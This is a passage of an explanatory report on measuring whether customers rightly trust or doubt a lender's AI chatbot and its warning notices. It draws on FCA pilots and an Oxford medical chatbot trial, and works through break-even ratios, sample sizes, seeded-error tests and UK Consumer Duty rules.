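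The FCA found a similar mismatch in one of two pilots on guidance written by language models (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025, *Money Talks*). It asked people to choose a savings account in a simulation and gave them a page of questions and answers, a chatbot, or both. People who had only the chatbot chose the right account less often than the other two groups, even if they used the chatbot a lot. Adding the chatbot to the page did not help. But people in the chatbot groups were more likely to say they would use one for financial decisions.

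A quiz would not have revealed the problem either, because neither the page nor the chatbot had much effect on how well people understood the finance involved. The difference appeared only when participants had to pick an account. They could choose only from prepared questions, so the pilot is weak evidence about chatbots that let people type freely.

The FCA's experiment on credit refusals also found that people who learned more about an algorithm felt more confident but were worse at judging its decisions. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites earlier research in which people preferred and trusted the tool that gave them worse results. Yet researchers still rely on self-reports. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model increased people's sense that they understood an AI's decisions, and with it their trust. A convincing but misleading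 explanation could produce the same ratings.

### What to measure instead

A better test gives people something to do and scores the result. Five measures cover most of what the lender needs to know.

| Measure | How to score it | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting failure | Share of questions on which people correctly predict whether the system will be right | Customers see ten questions without the answers and say which ones the chatbot will get wrong |
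| Accepting wrong answers (overreliance) | Wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers shown | A customer decides to repay early because the chatbot wrongly says there is no fee |
| Rejecting right answers | Right answers rejected ÷ right answers shown | A customer calls staff to check a correct fee |
| Spotting an error in a decision | Share of faulty decisions that people challenge, alongside the share of sound ones | An applicant notices that the letter lists a loan she never had |
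| Knowing what to do next | Share of people who choose a suitable next step | A refused applicant asks for a review and names the wrong figure |

The lender should report how often people accept wrong answers together with how often they reject right ones, because it is easy to reduce one by increasing the other.

The ability to predict a model's failures matters most before someone asks it a question. The study that taught people a model's weak subjects measured this ability, but the measure can mislead, because a customer may correctly predict that a chatbot will get a fee wrong and still believe the fee when the chatbot states it confidently.

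Tests should score separately whether people can spot wrong data and whether they can spot bad rules, since the same explanation can help people find one and hide the other. The measure businesses can most easily forget is whether people know what to do next. An applicant who notices a wrong figure gains nothing if she thinks she must prove the error before she writes back.

With five measures, one will probably improve by chance, so the lender should choose its main measure before the test starts. In the credit experiment, Belton and colleagues recorded in advance that their main outcome would be how many of five decisions each person judged correctly.

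### Testing people and models together

Customers may do badly with a lender's chatbot even if it is accurate and they understand its answers. Testing the chatbot and the customers separately might save the lender money, but it can miss this problem. A medical trial led by Andrew Bean at Oxford, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, shows why.

Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one in which a young man develops a severe headache after a night out. Researchers randomly assigned 1,298 members of the public to work through scenarios with one of three language models or with any other method they chose, which for most was a search engine. Participants had to say what the problem might be and what to do about it, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table combines figures from *LLMs for Medical Consultation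 Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) and Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

| Who worked on the scenario | Identified the condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | Just over 56% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | About 44% |
| People using other methods | Over 40% | No worse than people using the models |

People using a model that could identify the condition 19 times out of 20 did worse than people with a search engine. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) gives three reasons. Users often did not know what information the model needed, slight changes in their wording led to very different answers, and the answers mixed good advice with bad. For example, two participants described symptoms of the same kind of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o. One wrote that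 they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever" and got the correct advice to seek help at once. The other wrote of a "terrible headache" and got a suggestion that it was a migraine and that they should rest in a dark room. In other cases the model's answer included the right condition, but the participant ignored it.

Testing the model and the people separately would have missed some of these problems, because neither test includes the step where people leave out details. In one, the model gets the full scenario, and in the other, people judge a finished answer. Expertise may not solve the problem either. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes a trial with 50 doctors in which access to a language model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. The lender should therefore test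 its loan officers with the summariser as well as its customers with the chatbot.

The trial has limits. Participants imagined their symptoms, and someone in real pain might describe it better or worse. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which were among the best in late 2024 but are now two years old. Newer models know more medicine, but the tested models already had little room to improve in that area. Newer models might have narrowed the gap by asking better questions.

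Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with 2026 models. The closest study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with real symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation. The other four drew out more information, by asking follow-up questions or keeping the conversation going for several turns, and were on average about 28% more accurate. An answer counted as accurate if the chatbot's list of five possible conditions included the one the user said a health professional had diagnosed. The result supports Bean's view that missing information is a large part of the problem. It cannot show whether people now make better decisions, because the study did not score what they decided to do and the user-led version ran on an old model, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

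The lender's chatbot has the same weakness. Whether a customer pays a fee depends on when her loan began, and she may not think to mention it. If staff write the test questions, they will include the date because they know it matters. The lender should give test customers a sample loan agreement and a goal ("you have come into some money and want to be rid of this loan") and let them write their own messages. Wording affects results even in tests without human participants. According to *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), models' measured performance in judging medical urgency depends partly on whether the test messages resemble an exam or a patient's own words.

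### Comparing two notices

Suppose the chatbot gets 60 of every 1,000 answers wrong, and the lender tests two notices. With notice A, customers accept 60% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones. With notice B, which is sterner, they accept 50% of wrong answers and 82% of right ones.

| Per 1,000 answers | Notice A | Notice B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 60 × 0.60 = 36 | 60 × 0.50 = 30 |
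| Right answers rejected | 940 × 0.10 = 94 | 940 × 0.18 ≈ 169 |

Compared with Notice A, Notice B prevents six mistakes but causes about 75 needless doubts. It is better only if accepting a wrong answer does more than about 12.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one (75.2 ÷ 6). Counting customers' correct reactions would ignore this difference in harm, because it gives a £300 fee the same weight as a five-minute call. A would then look better, with 870 correct reactions to about 801 for B.

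By the lender's early-repayment figures, a wrong answer about fees costs customers only about £21 on average, because most people who get one do not repay early. A call would have caught the mistake and costs £5 of their time, so accepting the wrong answer costs £16 more than checking it. That is 3.2 times the £5 cost of doubting a right answer, far below 12.5 times. If other mistakes cost about the same, showing notice B beside every answer would do more harm than good.

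The result changes if the lender shows the notice only beside answers about early-repayment fees, 30% of which are wrong. For any pair of notices,

break-even ratio = (share of answers right × extra right answers rejected) ÷ (share of answers wrong × fewer wrong answers accepted).

For fees, this is (0.70 × 0.08) ÷ (0.30 × 0.10), or about 1.9. Because 3.2 is higher, notice B now does more good than harm, assuming customers react to it the same way on this subject.

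### How many people the test needs

Small tests cannot reliably detect a ten-point difference. For an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference, the lender needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

judgements of wrong answers for each notice, where p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates. With 60% and 50%, n is 7.85 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 385. The eight-point difference on right answers needs about 290.

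Only 6% of the chatbot's normal answers are wrong, so the lender would have to show customers more than 6,400 answers with each notice to include 385 wrong ones. It can show fewer by seeding errors, which means deliberately including extra wrong answers. If each person judges twenty answers, five of them wrong, 77 people per notice would be enough, provided the judgements were independent. But some people are trusting about everything, so five judgements from one person contain less information than five from different people. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between a person's judgements, the number of people needed rises by a factor of 1.8 (1 + 4 × 0.2), to about 140 per notice, or 280 in all. At £5 per person, that would cost £1,400, about an eighth of what wrong answers about early repayment cost customers each month.

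With only 20 people per notice, the lender could reliably detect a difference of about 25 percentage points, such as 60% against 35%. That would be enough to reveal that a notice fails badly or that customers misread a sentence, but not to choose between two reasonable drafts.

Even the larger test leaves some doubt. If it measured a 10-point difference in wrong answers, the true difference could be from about 3 to 17 points. The break-even ratio for showing notice B everywhere would then be between about 7 and 42, so 3.2 would still be too low. For fee questions, the ratio would be between about 1.1 and 6.2. That range includes 3.2, so the lender would be less sure that B is better there.

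### Running the test

The lender could proceed as follows.

1. Choose the main measure, and decide how large a difference would change the lender's mind.
2. Have staff check the wording for accuracy, and use software to check its reading level.
3. Write tasks based on real chats, and take the seeded errors from mistakes the chatbot has actually made.
4. Assign people at random to the new notice, the current one, or an empty one of the same length.
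5. Record what they do, and ask for their opinions last.
6. Repeat the test on a smaller scale after each model update.

The checks in step 2 take little effort but cannot replace the other steps. In their other pilot, Ahmed and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write simple definitions of financial terms. FCA staff scored over 90% of the definitions 4 or 5 out of 5 on every criterion, and the best ones lowered the reading age from 14–16 to 9–10. But the staff's scores correlated very little with the software's, partly because the software gave a good definition a lower score if it differed from the original. The models also produced some childish examples, because the researchers had told them to write for an eight-year-old. Neither method could show whether a customer would understand the definitions.

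Customers in step 3 should see the seeded errors only in a simulation with made-up accounts, and the lender should tell them afterwards which answers were wrong. Five of the 20 test answers are wrong, a far higher share than in normal use, which may make people suspicious. Both groups see the same mix, so the comparison is still fair, but the lender should not expect customers to be as careful in real life. The empty notice in step 4 shows whether people respond to a notice's content or merely to its presence.

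Less confident readers and people who speak English as a second language should take part from the start, because a notice that works on average may fail them. For example, "30 out of every 100 answers about early-repayment fees" is hard to understand for someone who doesn't know what "early repayment" means. A separate statistical test for each group would need another 280 people, which a small lender can't afford. It can instead sit with five or six people from each group, ask them to do the tasks aloud, and rewrite any wording they get stuck on. Online panels are a poor way to find people who struggle with screens, so the lender should invite some through its branches or a local advice charity.

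Repeating the test matters because an update can change which answers are wrong. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* compared ChatGPT's answers to the same 61 questions in 2024 and 2026. Eight of the 2024 answers contained clinically relevant mistakes. By 2026, four of those were fully correct and four were still misleading, though three of the misleading ones had improved. A leaflet warning patients about all eight would have been out of date on half of them. If the lender's error rates change, it can put the new rates into the break-even formula straight away, but it has to test a rewritten notice on people again to learn whether the notice works.

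After launch, complaints can reveal problems that the test missed. Staff should record which notice each complaining customer saw, whether they understood it, and which version of the model they used. A complaint such as "I saw the warning but thought it meant other people's loans" is more useful than a satisfaction score. The number of complaints is harder to interpret, since many mistakes go unnoticed. The lender can also check what customers did next. If 50 of them received a wrong answer about fees last month, its records will show how many called before repaying.

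### What UK rules already require

British financial firms also have a legal reason to test. The Consumer Duty, a set of FCA rules, requires them to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. It does not mention explaining AI, as Belton and colleagues point out, but it covers what firms tell customers. The FCA Handbook's *PRIN 2A.5 Consumer Duty* requires firms, where appropriate, to test communications before sending them. A notice about fee errors and a refusal letter both seem worth testing, since a customer who misunderstands either may lose money.

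A firm must also correct any faults it finds. Under the FCA Handbook's *The Consumer Duty* (2024), it may have to change the product or process if better wording would not be enough. So if customers still misunderstand the fees after every notice the lender tries, the lender should stop redrafting and send fee questions to staff.

Another rule in the same section applies when a firm deals with a customer one to one, in a branch, by telephone or in "other interactive dialogue", which might include a chatbot. Where appropriate, the firm must ask whether she understands and has more questions. Asking is worthwhile because it lets her say that she doesn't understand. Her saying that she does is much weaker evidence, for the reasons the pension experiment showed, and the lender would learn more by asking, "What will you do before you repay?"

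The FCA surveyed 38 firms in September 2025, according to FIN's *FCA sets out good practice for consumer understanding outcome*, and published its findings the following March. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings on approach to consumer understanding outcome* (2026) reports that the faults it found included weak evidence of testing. The FCA expects firms to test in proportion to their size. A small lender might test the fee warning on 280 people, hold half a dozen interviews about the refusal letter, and have a Polish speaker read the line telling customers they can ask questions in Polish, without testing it further.
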